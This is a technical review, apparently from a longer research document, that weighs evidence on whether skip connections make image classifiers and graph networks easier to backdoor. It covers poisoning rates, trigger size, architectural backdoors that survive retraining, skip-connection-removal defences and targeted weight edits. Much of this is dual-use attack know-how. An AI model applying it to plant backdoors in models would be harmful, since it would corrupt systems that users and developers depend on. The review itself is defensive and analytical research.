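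Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar difference with small visible marks, some of them a single pixel. They added 250 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, which is 5% of one class but only about 0.5% of the training set. This was often too few to install a backdoor in a VGG network. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on roughly 90% of triggered images or more. Their ResNet also fell below 90% in 6 of 18 runs, with a low of 74%. They don't give VGG's success rates at this level, so we can't tell how large the difference was. With 500 poisoned images, the average success rates were nearly equal, at 96.0% for VGG and 97.2% for the ResNet.

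Tran and colleagues developed a way to find poisoned images. They collected the network's internal outputs for all images with the same label, found the direction in which these outputs varied most, and removed the images with the most extreme values along it. The method failed on raw pixels because the trigger was too weak to stand out from the ordinary differences between images. Inside VGG, a plain network, the trigger stood out clearly, and the method removed every poisoned image in 13 of the 18 runs with 500 poisoned images. A plain network that has learned a trigger therefore amplifies it relative to other differences between images, rather than diluting it.

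### The activation ratio in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues compared five backdoor attacks on three networks: an 18-layer ResNet, a VGG19 with batch normalization, and ConvNeXt-tiny, which has residual blocks like the ResNet. The three attacks with dynamic triggers, which vary from image to image, were generally less successful on VGG19. The other two attacks use a fixed trigger. One blends a faint pattern into the whole image and was about equally successful on all three networks. The other pastes on a small patch and was especially successful on VGG19.

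To look for the cause, Wu and colleagues defined a backdoor activation ratio for each layer. They fed the network equal numbers of clean and triggered images and, for each neuron, picked the k images that activated it most strongly. The neuron's ratio is the share of those k images that contain the trigger. If 90 of a neuron's top 100 images contain it, the ratio is 0.9. The layer's ratio is the highest ratio among its neurons.

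The scores closely tracked attack success. They were fairly stable in the two residual networks but varied a lot in VGG19, where they were sometimes very low even in the last layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's activation as it passes through the network, but describe their analysis as preliminary.

The ratio is weak evidence for amplification for two reasons. First, it depends only on the order of the activations, not their size. A neuron that outputs 1.00 for every clean image and 1.01 for every triggered one scores 1, and so does a neuron that outputs 1 and 100. Second, a low score in the last layers may result from the attack's failure. If training never links the trigger to the target class, late neurons would not be expected to respond to the trigger, even if the earlier layers preserved it.

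The three networks also differ in many ways besides their skip connections. After ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, VGG19 reached a clean accuracy of 44.9%, the ResNet 57.8%, and ConvNeXt 66.1%. A network that learns the main task less well may also be worse at learning a subtle trigger.

### Where VGG is easier to poison

In the variant with random trigger values, the comparison between VGG19 and ResNet-34 reverses at a lower poisoning rate. With 0.2% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 11% of the time on ResNet-34 and 22% on VGG19. In a variant that used the same value throughout the trigger, it succeeded 23% of the time on ResNet-34 and 29% on VGG19. These differences come from attacks with 100 poisoned images and may well be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack's success often varies widely with the random choice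 of images to poison, and they found that this choice mattered more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%.

The ImageNet results are harder to dismiss. The table shows Hammoud and Ghanem's main attack at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with the networks ordered by their accuracy before poisoning.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 70.9% | 84.7% |
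| VGG19 | 72.1% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.4% | 96.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.1% | 95.3% |

On the largest of the four datasets, ResNet-18, which has skip connections, is the network that resists the backdoor, and VGG19 is easier to poison than two of the three ResNets. The success rates follow almost the same order as the clean accuracies. This also fits the three smaller datasets, where VGG19 had the lowest clean accuracy and the strongest resistance to poisoning. Five or six networks per dataset are too few to establish a rule, but how well a network learns in general explains VGG19's position on all four datasets, better than skip connections do, which explain it on only three.

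A much larger study supports this. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored models to find out which properties of an attack matter most. They compared VGG-19, ResNet-152, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, at poisoning rates between 0.5% and 2%, and repeated every experiment five times. VGG was the most vulnerable in most cases, especially on CIFAR-10, and AlexNet was the most resistant on all three datasets. Neither VGG nor AlexNet has skip connections, and the ResNet, which does, ranked between them.

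### Poisoning only the last layer

Abad and colleagues used transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network already trained on a large dataset and retrains a small part of it for a new task. In VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet, they retrained only the last layer and the batch normalization layers. This makes their result more relevant to dilution than a comparison of fully trained networks would be, because VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers had learned their weights from clean photographs and had not been trained to preserve a trigger. The attack usually worked better on VGG than on ResNet, even though VGG's last layer should have received too little of the trigger to learn from if plain stacks dilute such signals. However, the batch normalization layers could still adapt and may have strengthened the trigger before it reached the last layer.

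An experiment on ImageNet rules out that possibility. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) froze every layer except the last. They added 600 poisoned images, 0.05% of the dataset, and averaged the results over ten randomly chosen pairs of classes. The trigger was a patch covering about 2% of the image.

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
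|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | transformer | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| ViT-Base | transformer | 79.1% | 61.4% |
| VGG16 | plain convolutional | 71.6% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-18 | residual convolutional | 66.7% | 41.8% |
| PatchConv | transformer | 80.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-50 | residual convolutional | 73.9% | 34.8% |

The trigger survived VGG16's frozen layers well enough to work on 55% of images, more than in either ResNet. Some of the difference may come from how well the attacker computed the poisoned images, which is done separately for each network, and ten pairs of classes is a small sample. Even so, VGG16's higher success rate makes it unlikely that its layers diluted the trigger much more than the ResNets' layers did.

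Clean accuracy doesn't predict poisoning success here, though it did in Hammoud and Ghanem's ImageNet results. PatchConv is much harder to poison than the less accurate ViT-Base, and ResNet-50 is slightly harder to poison than the less accurate ResNet-18. General learning ability may matter less when only one layer is trained.

### A score for structural compatibility

Wang and colleagues' study of federated learning has the most detailed numerical argument for the claim. They simulated 100 participants, some of them malicious, training a shared model, and compared a multi-scale "fractal" trigger with a conventional fixed one. To explain why success varied between architectures, Wang and colleagues defined two scores. The first, structural response sensitivity (SRS), adds up the responses of a network's layers to a trigger δ:

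SRS(δ) = α₁R₁(δ) + α₂R₂(δ) + … + α_L R_L(δ)

Rₗ(δ) is the size of the derivative of layer l's output with respect to the trigger, and αₗ is a weight that reflects the layer's importance. The second score, the structural compatibility coefficient (SCC), divides the sensitivity to the fractal trigger by the sensitivity to the fixed one:

SCC = SRS(δ_fractal) / SRS(δ_fixed)

A value above 1 is supposed to mean that the architecture favours the fractal trigger.

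Across architectures on CIFAR-10, the correlation between SCC and attack success was 0.91. To succeed 85% of the time, the attacker had to poison 5% of the data on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, about 12% on ViT-Base, and substantially more than 5% on VGG-16. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on ViT-Base and significantly more often on the residual and dense networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that multi-path networks amplify and retain the perturbation.

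The scores can't support that conclusion, partly because of how Wang and colleagues define them. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to the trigger is the layer's Jacobian at the triggered image. It describes how the output would respond to a further small change in any direction, and doesn't measure what happened to the trigger. In a linear network the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so SCC equals 1 for every pair of triggers, even if the network preserves one and erases the other. Real networks are not linear, but the Jacobian changes little between two images that differ only by faint triggers.

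Even with a better measure of response, SCC would show only which of two triggers a network preserves better, not how much of either survives, which is what the claim is about. SCC is a ratio that compares two triggers within one network, so a network that preserved both perfectly would score 1, and so would one that shrank both to a thousandth of their size.

The layer weights αₗ also make the comparison partly circular. Wang and colleagues give higher weights to deeper layers and to layers with residual or dense connections, on the grounds that these have more influence on the prediction. A residual network therefore gets a higher SRS than a plain one even if their layers respond identically. The effect on SCC is smaller because the same weights appear in the numerator and denominator, but they don't cancel unless the fractal trigger's advantage is the same in every layer.

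In practice, the attack estimates SRS from the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights instead of using these definitions. It calculates how much the gradient's size changes when the trigger is present and averages this over a set of probe images. The estimate includes no layer-by-layer responses and no αₗ. It indicates how strongly a triggered image would push the weights during training, so it reflects learning more than retention. An architecture could score well because it learns the trigger quickly, even if its layers transmit the trigger no differently from those of other architectures.

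Part of the 0.91 correlation may come from the design of the attack. Wang and colleagues use the same poisoning rate for every architecture, but they multiply the trigger's strength by SCC raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a network with an SCC of 1.44 gets a trigger 20% stronger than a network with an SCC of 1. Another rule weakens the trigger for networks with a high SRS, so the net effect is unclear. But because the attack adjusts its strength to SCC, it can't provide an independent test of whether SCC predicts success.

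The correlation is also based on very few networks. The setup lists four architectures for CIFAR-10, and the results also mention a shallow convolutional network. If the two measures were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of at least 0.91 in either direction would occur about 9% of the time with four networks and about 3% of the time with five.

Another of their experiments suggests that SCC isn't really a property of the architecture. With ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, choosing the malicious participants by their SCC raised the success rate from 68.3% to 89.2%. The participants all trained the same architecture, so the differences in their scores must have come from their data or the state of their training. Wang and colleagues also say that participants with identical networks can respond very differently.

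ViT-Base is the study's clearest evidence that skip connections aren't enough to make a network easy to poison. Like other transformers, it has skip connections, yet it was harder to poison than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Wang and colleagues put it in a separate self-attention category and suggest that attention suppresses local patterns. If so, the study's only transformer and its only VGG resist the attack for different reasons.

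The paper's conclusion describes an attack that does not appear in the experiments, with a different name and a different kind of trigger, and claims 94.5% success on CIFAR-10 with less than 5% poisoning. In the experiments, the success rate for ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning is 89.2%. The conclusion seems to belong to another manuscript, which makes it harder to trust that the remaining figures all describe the method in the text.

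### Backdoors in vision transformers

Other researchers have found transformers easier to poison than Wang and colleagues did. In Subramanya and colleagues' experiment, two of the three transformers were more vulnerable than any of the convolutional networks. Poisoning success ranged from 38% to 84% among the transformers, a spread more than twice the difference between VGG16 and either ResNet. All three transformers have skip connections, so other features of their design or training must matter a great deal.

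Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) compared two transformers with three convolutional networks in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. They took networks pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on data that was less than 10% poisoned. The table shows the success rates of a patch trigger, in per cent. BiT is a large residual network.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
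|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.5 | 96.5 | 98.0 |
| DeiT | 97.8 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| BiT | 97.1 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| VGG11 | 97.0 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

Doan and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks. VGG11 has the lowest attack success rate on all three datasets, which fits the claim about skip connections, but it also has the lowest clean accuracy on all three. With a trigger that slightly distorts the whole image, every network's success rate is above 98% and the small gap between VGG11 and the others almost disappears. Most of these success rates are too close to 100% to show much about how easily each network learns a backdoor. A comparison at lower poisoning rates would be more informative, because Hammoud and Ghanem found the largest differences there.

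Transformers and convolutional networks seem to use a patch trigger differently. Doan and colleagues removed random square pieces from test images that contained the trigger, and the chance of removing the trigger was the same for every network. Removing a few pieces reduced the attack's success sharply in ViT but much less in the convolutional networks, where success sometimes rose again as more pieces were removed. This later rise may have occurred because the convolutional networks responded to the gaps as they would to a trigger.

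Subramanya and colleagues found a similar contrast when they covered the part of the image that seemed to influence the prediction most. This cut the success rate from 61.4% to 16.4% in ViT-Base but barely changed it in ResNet-50 (from 34.8% to 37.2%). They had to locate this part of the image differently in the two kinds of network, which may explain some of the contrast. Skip connections are unlikely to explain it, since both networks have them.

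### Capacity, normalization and trigger type

Abad and colleagues attribute VGG's vulnerability to its capacity. VGG has the most neurons of their four networks, and they believe that larger networks can store a backdoor learned from very few examples. Their results for AlexNet are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The attack almost never worked when they retrained only AlexNet's last layer, so they retrained its last three. With the standard layer sizes, this gave AlexNet more than 50 million trainable weights on CIFAR-10, roughly a thousand times as many as VGG, but it was still the most resistant network. They suspect that the placement of AlexNet's dropout layers, which randomly switch off neurons during training, may play a part, but say this needs further study.

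The number of parameters doesn't explain Hammoud and Ghanem's results either. DenseNet-121 has fewer parameters than ResNet-18, but at a poisoning rate of 0.1% the attack succeeded 87% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 1.5% of the time on ResNet-18.

Normalization may affect how easily a network is poisoned, but none of these studies isolates its effect. A batch normalization layer multiplies each channel by a trainable number, so training can amplify the channels that respond to a trigger. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, the three networks that were easier to poison all had trainable batch normalization, and AlexNet had none. But the VGG19 in BackdoorBench also had batch normalization and still resisted dynamic triggers. Training the same VGG with and without batch normalization on the same poisoned data would show how much it matters.

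The type of trigger affects the ranking, but not consistently. BackdoorBench suggests that VGG is vulnerable to patches and resistant to dynamic triggers, and VGG's resistance to Hammoud and Ghanem's faint triggers seems to fit that pattern. But Tran and colleagues' small marks, which are closer to patches, were harder to install in VGG. Doan and colleagues also found patches slightly less successful on VGG11, while their image-wide distortion, which BackdoorBench counts as a dynamic trigger, worked almost perfectly.

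The size of the trigger can matter more than the architecture. In one comparison, Abad and colleagues widened a square patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width, and the success rate on ResNet-152 rose from 40% to more than 90% at the same poisoning rate. In another, the same change raised the success rate on GoogLeNet from about 10% to more than 80%. They conclude that trigger size has more influence than the poisoning rate. Two studies that use slightly different patches could therefore rank the same networks differently, especially near the point where the backdoor starts to work.

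### Learning speed

VGG's resistance is clearest when researchers train the whole network on a few hundred poisoned images or fewer. It shrinks or disappears when they add more poisoned images, and it reverses in the two studies that froze most of the network. We would expect this pattern if VGG transmits triggers about as well as a ResNet but needs more examples to learn them.

A network can also fit a small number of poisoned images without learning the trigger. It could use the ordinary details of each photograph to memorize the false labels of the 200 poisoned images in Hammoud and Ghanem's experiment. Clean accuracy would then stay high and the trigger would have no effect on new images, as happened with VGG19. With 500 images, learning the trigger may become easier than memorizing each image. Hammoud and Ghanem don't report how well VGG19 fitted its poisoned training images, so we can't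 tell whether it memorized or ignored them.

Differences in learning speed don't completely rule out dilution. If a plain network shrinks the trigger relative to the rest of the image early in training, its later layers receive a weak cue, and the network may need more poisoned examples to start learning it. Once the network responds to the trigger, training would strengthen the response and the dilution would disappear, which fits VGG19's jump from 1.6% to 99.4%. The theory of random ReLU networks gives little reason to expect plain networks to dilute the trigger more at the very start, since a small perturbation keeps its relative size with or without skip connections. The difference could still develop during the first passes through the data.

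The available measurements of learning speed can't settle this, because Wu and colleagues made them only on an 18-layer ResNet. Even on that network, speed depended on the trigger. The network learned stronger triggers faster, but it learned images with a small patch more slowly than clean images. The small-patch attack still worked well eventually. Wu and colleagues think the random changes developers make to training images, such as cropping, interfere with a patch that small.

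## Altering only the skip connections in poisoned networks

An experimenter can test how a skip connection affects attack success by altering that one connection in a poisoned network. The training data, the trigger and all the weights stay the same, so any difference in attack success must come from the alteration. Comparing a ResNet with VGG19 can't isolate the effect of skip connections, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

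A drop in attack success after removing a skip connection may come from general damage to the network rather than from blocking the trigger. Later layers were trained on the sum x + F(x) and may fail when they receive F(x) alone. Clean accuracy helps distinguish the two explanations. If attack success falls sharply while clean accuracy holds, the connection mattered more to the backdoor than to the ordinary task. If both fall sharply, we learn very little about the backdoor.

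Weakening skip connections during training tests whether a backdoor can form without them, while weakening them after training tests whether an existing backdoor uses them.

### Weaker skip connections during training

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, ran both tests on ResNet-18. They multiplied the skip connection by a number γ between 0 and 1, so that a block computes

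y = F(x) + γx

With γ = 1 this is an ordinary residual block, and with γ = 0 only the branch is left. (For their transfer attacks, Wu and colleagues did the opposite and weakened the branch's gradient.)

In the training test, Yang and colleagues applied γ to every skip connection while the network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Small values of γ barely affected attack success or clean accuracy. They conclude that backdoors can form in other parts of a network, and note that existing attacks also work on VGG.

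Altering only the skip connections is close to an ideal comparison, because a ResNet-18 with a very small γ is almost a plain network. With γ = 0.1, eight blocks in a row shrink the direct copy of the input to a hundred-millionth of its size. Yang and colleagues describe the change as weakening the gradient, but their formula also weakens the forward signal. If they weakened only the gradient, the trigger could still travel along the skip connections at full strength.

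They give no figures for this test, and their other experiments poison 5% of the training data. At that rate, we wouldn't expect to see a difference even if one exists, because VGG19's resistance to Hammoud and Ghanem's attack on CIFAR-10 had already disappeared at 1% poisoning. Repeating the test with 200 poisoned images would be more informative.

### Removing one skip connection from a trained network

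For the second test, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 normally on poisoned data and then lowered γ in one block at a time. They used two attacks, one with a small patch as its trigger and one that slightly warps the whole image. Lowering γ in some blocks, which they call critical layers, reduced attack success faster than clean accuracy. These blocks were similar for both attacks and were not necessarily the first or last in the network.

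They turned this finding into a defence for someone who receives a suspicious network and has some clean images but doesn't know the trigger. The defender first retrains the network with a trigger of their own and looks for the block where lowering γ weakens this substitute backdoor fastest. The defender then removes that block's skip connection from the suspicious network and fine-tunes the block on the clean images, which amount to 10% of the training data.

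The table shows what each step contributes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, as percentages. In the "correct labels" attack, the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so no label looks wrong.

| Dataset and attack | Unmodified | Skip connection removed | Fine-tuned only | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 92.0 / 97.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 96.7 | 89.1 / 0.3 |
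| CIFAR-10, blended | 90.9 / 83.1 | 21.6 / 0.0 | 91.7 / 55.9 | 88.6 / 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 92.2 / 100 | 18.7 / 0.0 | 92.1 / 99.3 | 89.9 / 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 91.5 / 96.8 | 12.8 / 0.0 | 91.1 / 93.5 | 88.8 / 0.4 |
| GTSRB, patch | 98.3 / 95.4 | 97.6 / 0.7 | 98.3 / 95.1 | 99.6 / 0.3 |
| GTSRB, blended | 98.7 / 87.5 | 88.0 / 25.1 | 99.5 / 59.7 | 99.5 / 0.2 |
| GTSRB, correct labels | 96.8 / 66.4 | 88.4 / 6.4 | 99.5 / 88.4 | 99.6 / 6.0 |
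| GTSRB, warping | 96.4 / 77.5 | 22.4 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 45.1 | 99.4 / 9.7 |

On CIFAR-10, removing one skip connection cut the patch attack's success from 97% to 0%, but clean accuracy fell to 14%, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning brought clean accuracy back to 89%, and attack success remained low, at 0.3%.

### Damage or a blocked trigger

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, object that the experiments show that the network needs its skip connections for ordinary use, but not that the backdoor in particular depends on them.

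The four CIFAR-10 results support the objection. A broken network that put every image in the same class would have a clean accuracy of 10%, and its attack success would be 0% unless that class was the target. A broken network might therefore show an attack success of exactly 0%, whichever route the trigger had taken. The same applies to the warping attack on GTSRB.

The patch attack on GTSRB is much harder to explain this way. Removing the skip connection cut attack success from 95.4% to 0.7% but lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network was not broken, since it still recognized almost 98% of traffic signs. In the other two GTSRB cases, clean accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points and attack success by 60 or more. The objection therefore holds for five of the eight cases and fails for the other three, most clearly for the patch attack.

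Even there, the backdoor may just have been more fragile than the ordinary task. Any disturbance of similar size might have disabled it, such as adding random noise to the block's output or weakening a branch in the same block, but Yang and colleagues report neither control. They also chose the block because attack success fell fastest there. That choice favours their explanation, although they made it using a substitute trigger.

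Fine-tuning the critical block alone left the success rate of the CIFAR-10 patch attack at 96.7%, while removing the skip connection first lowered it to 0.3%. This difference may be a specific effect of removing the connection, or it may arise because the block has more to relearn. An intact network already classifies clean images well, so fine-tuning probably changes its weights little. Without the connection, the block has to relearn much of its task from clean images only, and it could lose the backdoor for that reason. Resetting the block's weights and then fine-tuning with the skip connection in place could separate the two effects.

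Other defences in the same study removed backdoors without altering any skip connection. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the blended attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 83.1% to 0.8%, but barely affected the patch attack (96.3%). An older method called neural attention distillation reduced the patch attack's success rate to 0.9%.

Zhou and colleagues believe that the backdoor is hidden in the batch normalization layers, because they repaired poisoned networks by changing only those layers' parameters. This argument has the same weakness as the one they criticize. If a trigger's effect passes through several components in turn, blocking any one of them will stop it, so a successful repair doesn't show that the backdoor is in the repaired part.

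### A residual block altered by the attacker

Some attackers control the network's design as well as its training data. *BadRes* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022; not the He who introduced ResNet) changed how one block of a vision transformer combines its input with its branch's output, to strengthen the response to a trigger. With 10% of the training data poisoned, attacks on ImageNet succeeded 100% of the time against the altered transformer and 84% of the time against an ordinary transformer with the same kind of patch. On CIFAR-100 the rates were almost equal, at 96.0% and 95.6%, and on MNIST the ordinary transformer was slightly easier to poison.

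*BadRes* presents these results as evidence of a fundamental weakness in residual connections. But the ordinary residual network appears only as the baseline, and on average it is less vulnerable than the altered one. Measuring how much ordinary skip connections contribute would require a third network without them. Varying the strength of the altered connection hardly mattered. On a dataset of food photographs, quadrupling the strength changed attack success from 98.7% to 98.0%.

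The researchers also tested a second variant of the block, and take its attack success of 67% to 81% as a sign that skip connections preserve the trigger. But this variant reduced clean accuracy to between 17% and 34%. The paper describes attack success as the share of images assigned to the target class, but its formula counts every misclassified image. If the researchers used the formula as written, a network that misclassifies most clean images would score highly even without a backdoor. In their results, attack success does rise as clean accuracy falls.

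### A decoy path

If networks tend to learn backdoors through an easy route, a defender can add such a route during training and then remove it. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a small second branch, the decoy, that runs from the image straight to the classifier. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, the decoy had two convolutional layers and the main network was a 16-layer residual network. They trained the two together on data that was 10% poisoned, then discarded the decoy.

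At first, Zhu and colleagues averaged the predictions of the two branches. During the first few epochs, the decoy had higher attack success and lower clean accuracy than the main network. Their explanation is that a trigger looks similar in every poisoned image, so a few neurons can recognize it, while ordinary objects vary and require a deeper network.

Averaging then increases the decoy's lead. If a branch gives the label used in training a probability of p, the gradient on that label's score is proportional to

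p(1 − p)

If the decoy has reached p = 0.5 for a poisoned image and the main network is at 0.01, the decoy's gradient is about 25 times larger, so the decoy continues to learn faster. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, the two branches started with gradients of equal size, but the decoy's gradient soon became more than 20 times larger for images poisoned with a patch. The ratio exceeded 1,000 for two other attacks and stayed close to 1 for clean images.

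This lead doesn't last, because the main network eventually learns the backdoor too. A decoy doesn't reliably keep the main network clean with averaged training alone or with weights based on each branch's confidence. In an ablation with confidence-based weights and no further measures, average attack success over five attacks was still 90.8%. Zhu and colleagues therefore added four terms to the loss, which push the branches towards different features and predictions and keep each branch on the course it took in earlier epochs. With all four terms, average attack success in the main network was 0.5%, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for every attack.

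The decoy consists of layers that learn, so it is not a skip connection in the usual sense. The main network had skip connections of its own throughout and still ended up almost free of the backdoor. The decoy's short length is probably why it learned the backdoor, although it also contains an attention module that highlights small regions of the image, which makes a patch easier to find.

Residual networks also contain short learned paths, which pass through only a few branches. These paths might explain why residual networks sometimes learn a trigger from fewer poisoned images than VGG19 does.

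### Backdoors built into the architecture

An attacker who supplies the architecture can add a path solely to make the trigger work. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this mainly on VGG-11, a plain network. The best altered network classified 80.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 10.0% of images with the trigger, no better than chance.

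Ordinary data poisoning did equally well in this test (81.2% and 10.1%). But when the victim discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch on a clean dataset of faces, the poisoned network lost its backdoor completely, while the architectural one kept it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), cites a similar experiment on ImageNet. After retraining on clean data, the architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor stored in the weights.

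Bober-Irizar and colleagues argue that such a backdoor needs a direct link from the input to the output. Once an image has passed through several layers with unknown weights, the attacker can't be sure that any sign of the trigger is left. This supports a limited form of the claim about skip connections, since a dedicated path guarantees that a trigger survives whatever the weights are.

However, such a path responds to the trigger and stays inactive otherwise. An ordinary skip connection carries both the clean signal and the trigger, and the weights that follow determine whether the trigger changes the output. Childress and colleagues call skip connections "perfectly benign" in themselves and see a risk only when an attacker uses the extra routes to hide something. They also note that automated architecture searches often produce shallow, wide networks with many skip connections, which tests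 have often found more vulnerable to adversarial and poisoning attacks. That comparison has the same flaw as comparing ResNet with VGG, because the networks also differ in depth and width.

### Certificates for label poisoning

These experiments use particular attacks, so a better attack could change the results. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the worst that any attacker could do by flipping a limited share of the training labels. It studies graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours.

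Certifying a network against poisoning is difficult because every change to the labels produces a different trained network. With 20 labelled nodes in two classes and up to six flips, there are already 60,460 possible sets of labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues avoid training a network for each one by using the neural tangent kernel, which describes exactly how an infinitely wide network learns. For two nodes i and j, the kernel is

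Q_ij = average of (gradient of the output for i) · (gradient of the output for j)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights, and the average is over random initial weights. A large Q_ij means that training on node j strongly affects the prediction for node i. The kernel depends on the architecture, the features and the links, but not on the labels, so it stays the same whichever labels the attacker flips.

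With a suitable loss function, the trained network's prediction for a node t is the sign of

y₁α₁Q_t1 + y₂α₂Q_t2 + … + y_mα_mQ_tm

Each y is a training label, +1 or −1, and training sets each α to a number between 0 and a constant C. If C is small enough, every α equals C and we can check the flips by hand. Suppose a node has kernel values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 with three training nodes labelled +1, +1 and −1. The sum is 0.7C, so the prediction is positive. Flipping the second label leaves 0.1C, which is still positive, but flipping the first gives −0.5C, so a single flip can change the prediction.

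Flipping a label generally also changes the α values. These values solve an optimization problem with a single lowest value, so the researchers can replace training with the conditions that any solution must meet. Some of these conditions multiply a label by another quantity, and linear constraints can express these products exactly because a label can only be +1 or −1. Other conditions require at least one of two quantities to be zero, and the researchers express these exactly by adding variables that can only be 0 or 1. A standard solver then finds the most damaging set of flips.

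The result is exact for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for sufficiently wide finite ones. Exactness matters for comparing architectures, since with a loose bound, one design could look safer only because the bound is tighter for it.

The table gives the share of test predictions that stay the same when an attacker who may flip 10% of the labels chooses the most damaging flips. The attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set, and the shares would be much lower with a separate set for each prediction. The networks have one hidden layer, and the two on the right use different kinds of skip connection.

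| Data | No skip connections | Skip-α | Skip-PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (citations) | 55.6% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| Citeseer (citations) | 50.0% | 53.2% | 59.2% |
| Cora (citations) | 50.4% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| Wiki-CS (Wikipedia articles) | 71.6% | 71.6% | 73.6% |
| Polblogs (political blogs) | 42.4% | 42.4% | 57.6% |
| Synthetic graphs | 67.0% | 66.1% | 82.0% |

Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that skip connections preserve or improve certified robustness. Skip-PC scores higher on all six datasets, though some of the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. At other attack strengths, the networks with skip connections sometimes score slightly lower, but those differences are also within that variation. Other choices can matter more than skip connections. On Polblogs, replacing the ReLU with a function that leaves its input unchanged raised the share from 42.4%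 to 89.6%.

In networks with one, two and four hidden layers, greater depth generally lowered certified robustness or left it unchanged, with or without skip connections. The only reported exception was a four-layer network without skip connections, which did better than the one-layer version on Cora-ML when the attacker could flip few labels.

These results count against the broad claim that skip connections make networks easier to poison, but they don't test whether plain networks dilute a trigger. An attacker who flips labels adds nothing to the inputs, so there is no perturbation to trace through the layers. The damage depends on how training on one node affects the prediction for another. Skip connections also have a special benefit in graph networks, where they counteract the tendency of repeated averaging over neighbours to make all nodes look alike.

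A certificate for triggers would also have to cover changes to the features. Some of the same researchers had already developed a certificate for poisoned features, but it only gives a lower bound on robustness. Its calculation involves products of two continuous quantities that don't have to equal zero, and linear constraints can't represent these products exactly.

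## Changes to weights instead of inputs

An attacker can edit a stored model's weights, a memory fault can flip a bit in them, and a developer can round them to save space. These changes leave the inputs alone, but their effects still have to pass through the remaining layers to reach the output, so how the layers connect could matter here too.

### From a weight change to an output change

If someone replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + ΔW, the disturbance starts out as ΔWa, where a is the layer's input. If J is the Jacobian of everything after the multiplication, the output changes, to first order, by

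J ΔW a

In a residual network, ΔWa joins the shared signal at the end of its branch, and later skip connections carry it forward as they would a perturbation of the input. If several layers change at once, the first-order effects of those changes add together.

The disturbance ΔWa depends on the input, unlike a fixed pattern added to an image. Adding ε to the weight that links input j to output i changes output i by ε × aⱼ. The edit has no effect on an image for which aⱼ is zero, but even a tiny edit has a large effect if aⱼ is in the thousands.

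A deliberate edit to a layer's weights can change its output more than random noise of the same size. Adding ΔW to the weights W changes Wa by ΔWa, where a is the layer's input. If W has n columns, independent noise spreads over n input directions, and most of it is orthogonal to a, so it doesn't contribute to ΔWa. An attacker who knows a can align every row of ΔW with it. For the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), this makes ΔWa longer by a factor of about √n, which is about 32 for a layer with 1,000 inputs. The attacker can gain more by choosing a direction for ΔWa that later layers amplify.

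The errors from rounding weights usually resemble random noise. If the allowed values are Δ apart, the errors lie between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and have a typical size of Δ/√12. The effect of a bit flip depends mostly on which bit flips. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit integer, the worst flip moves a weight by only about half the available range.

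### Noise in one layer at a time

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that changes to weights in early layers should do the most damage. They prove that in plain networks with sufficiently large random weights, the average length of a curve of inputs grows at least exponentially with depth as it passes through the network. They do this by tracking the distance between two neighbouring points on the curve from one layer to the next. The same reasoning applies to a perturbation that starts in a later layer, so they conclude that a perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers after it.

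To test this, they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise of magnitude 0.25 lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points when added to the first layer, but by barely 2 points when added to the fifth.

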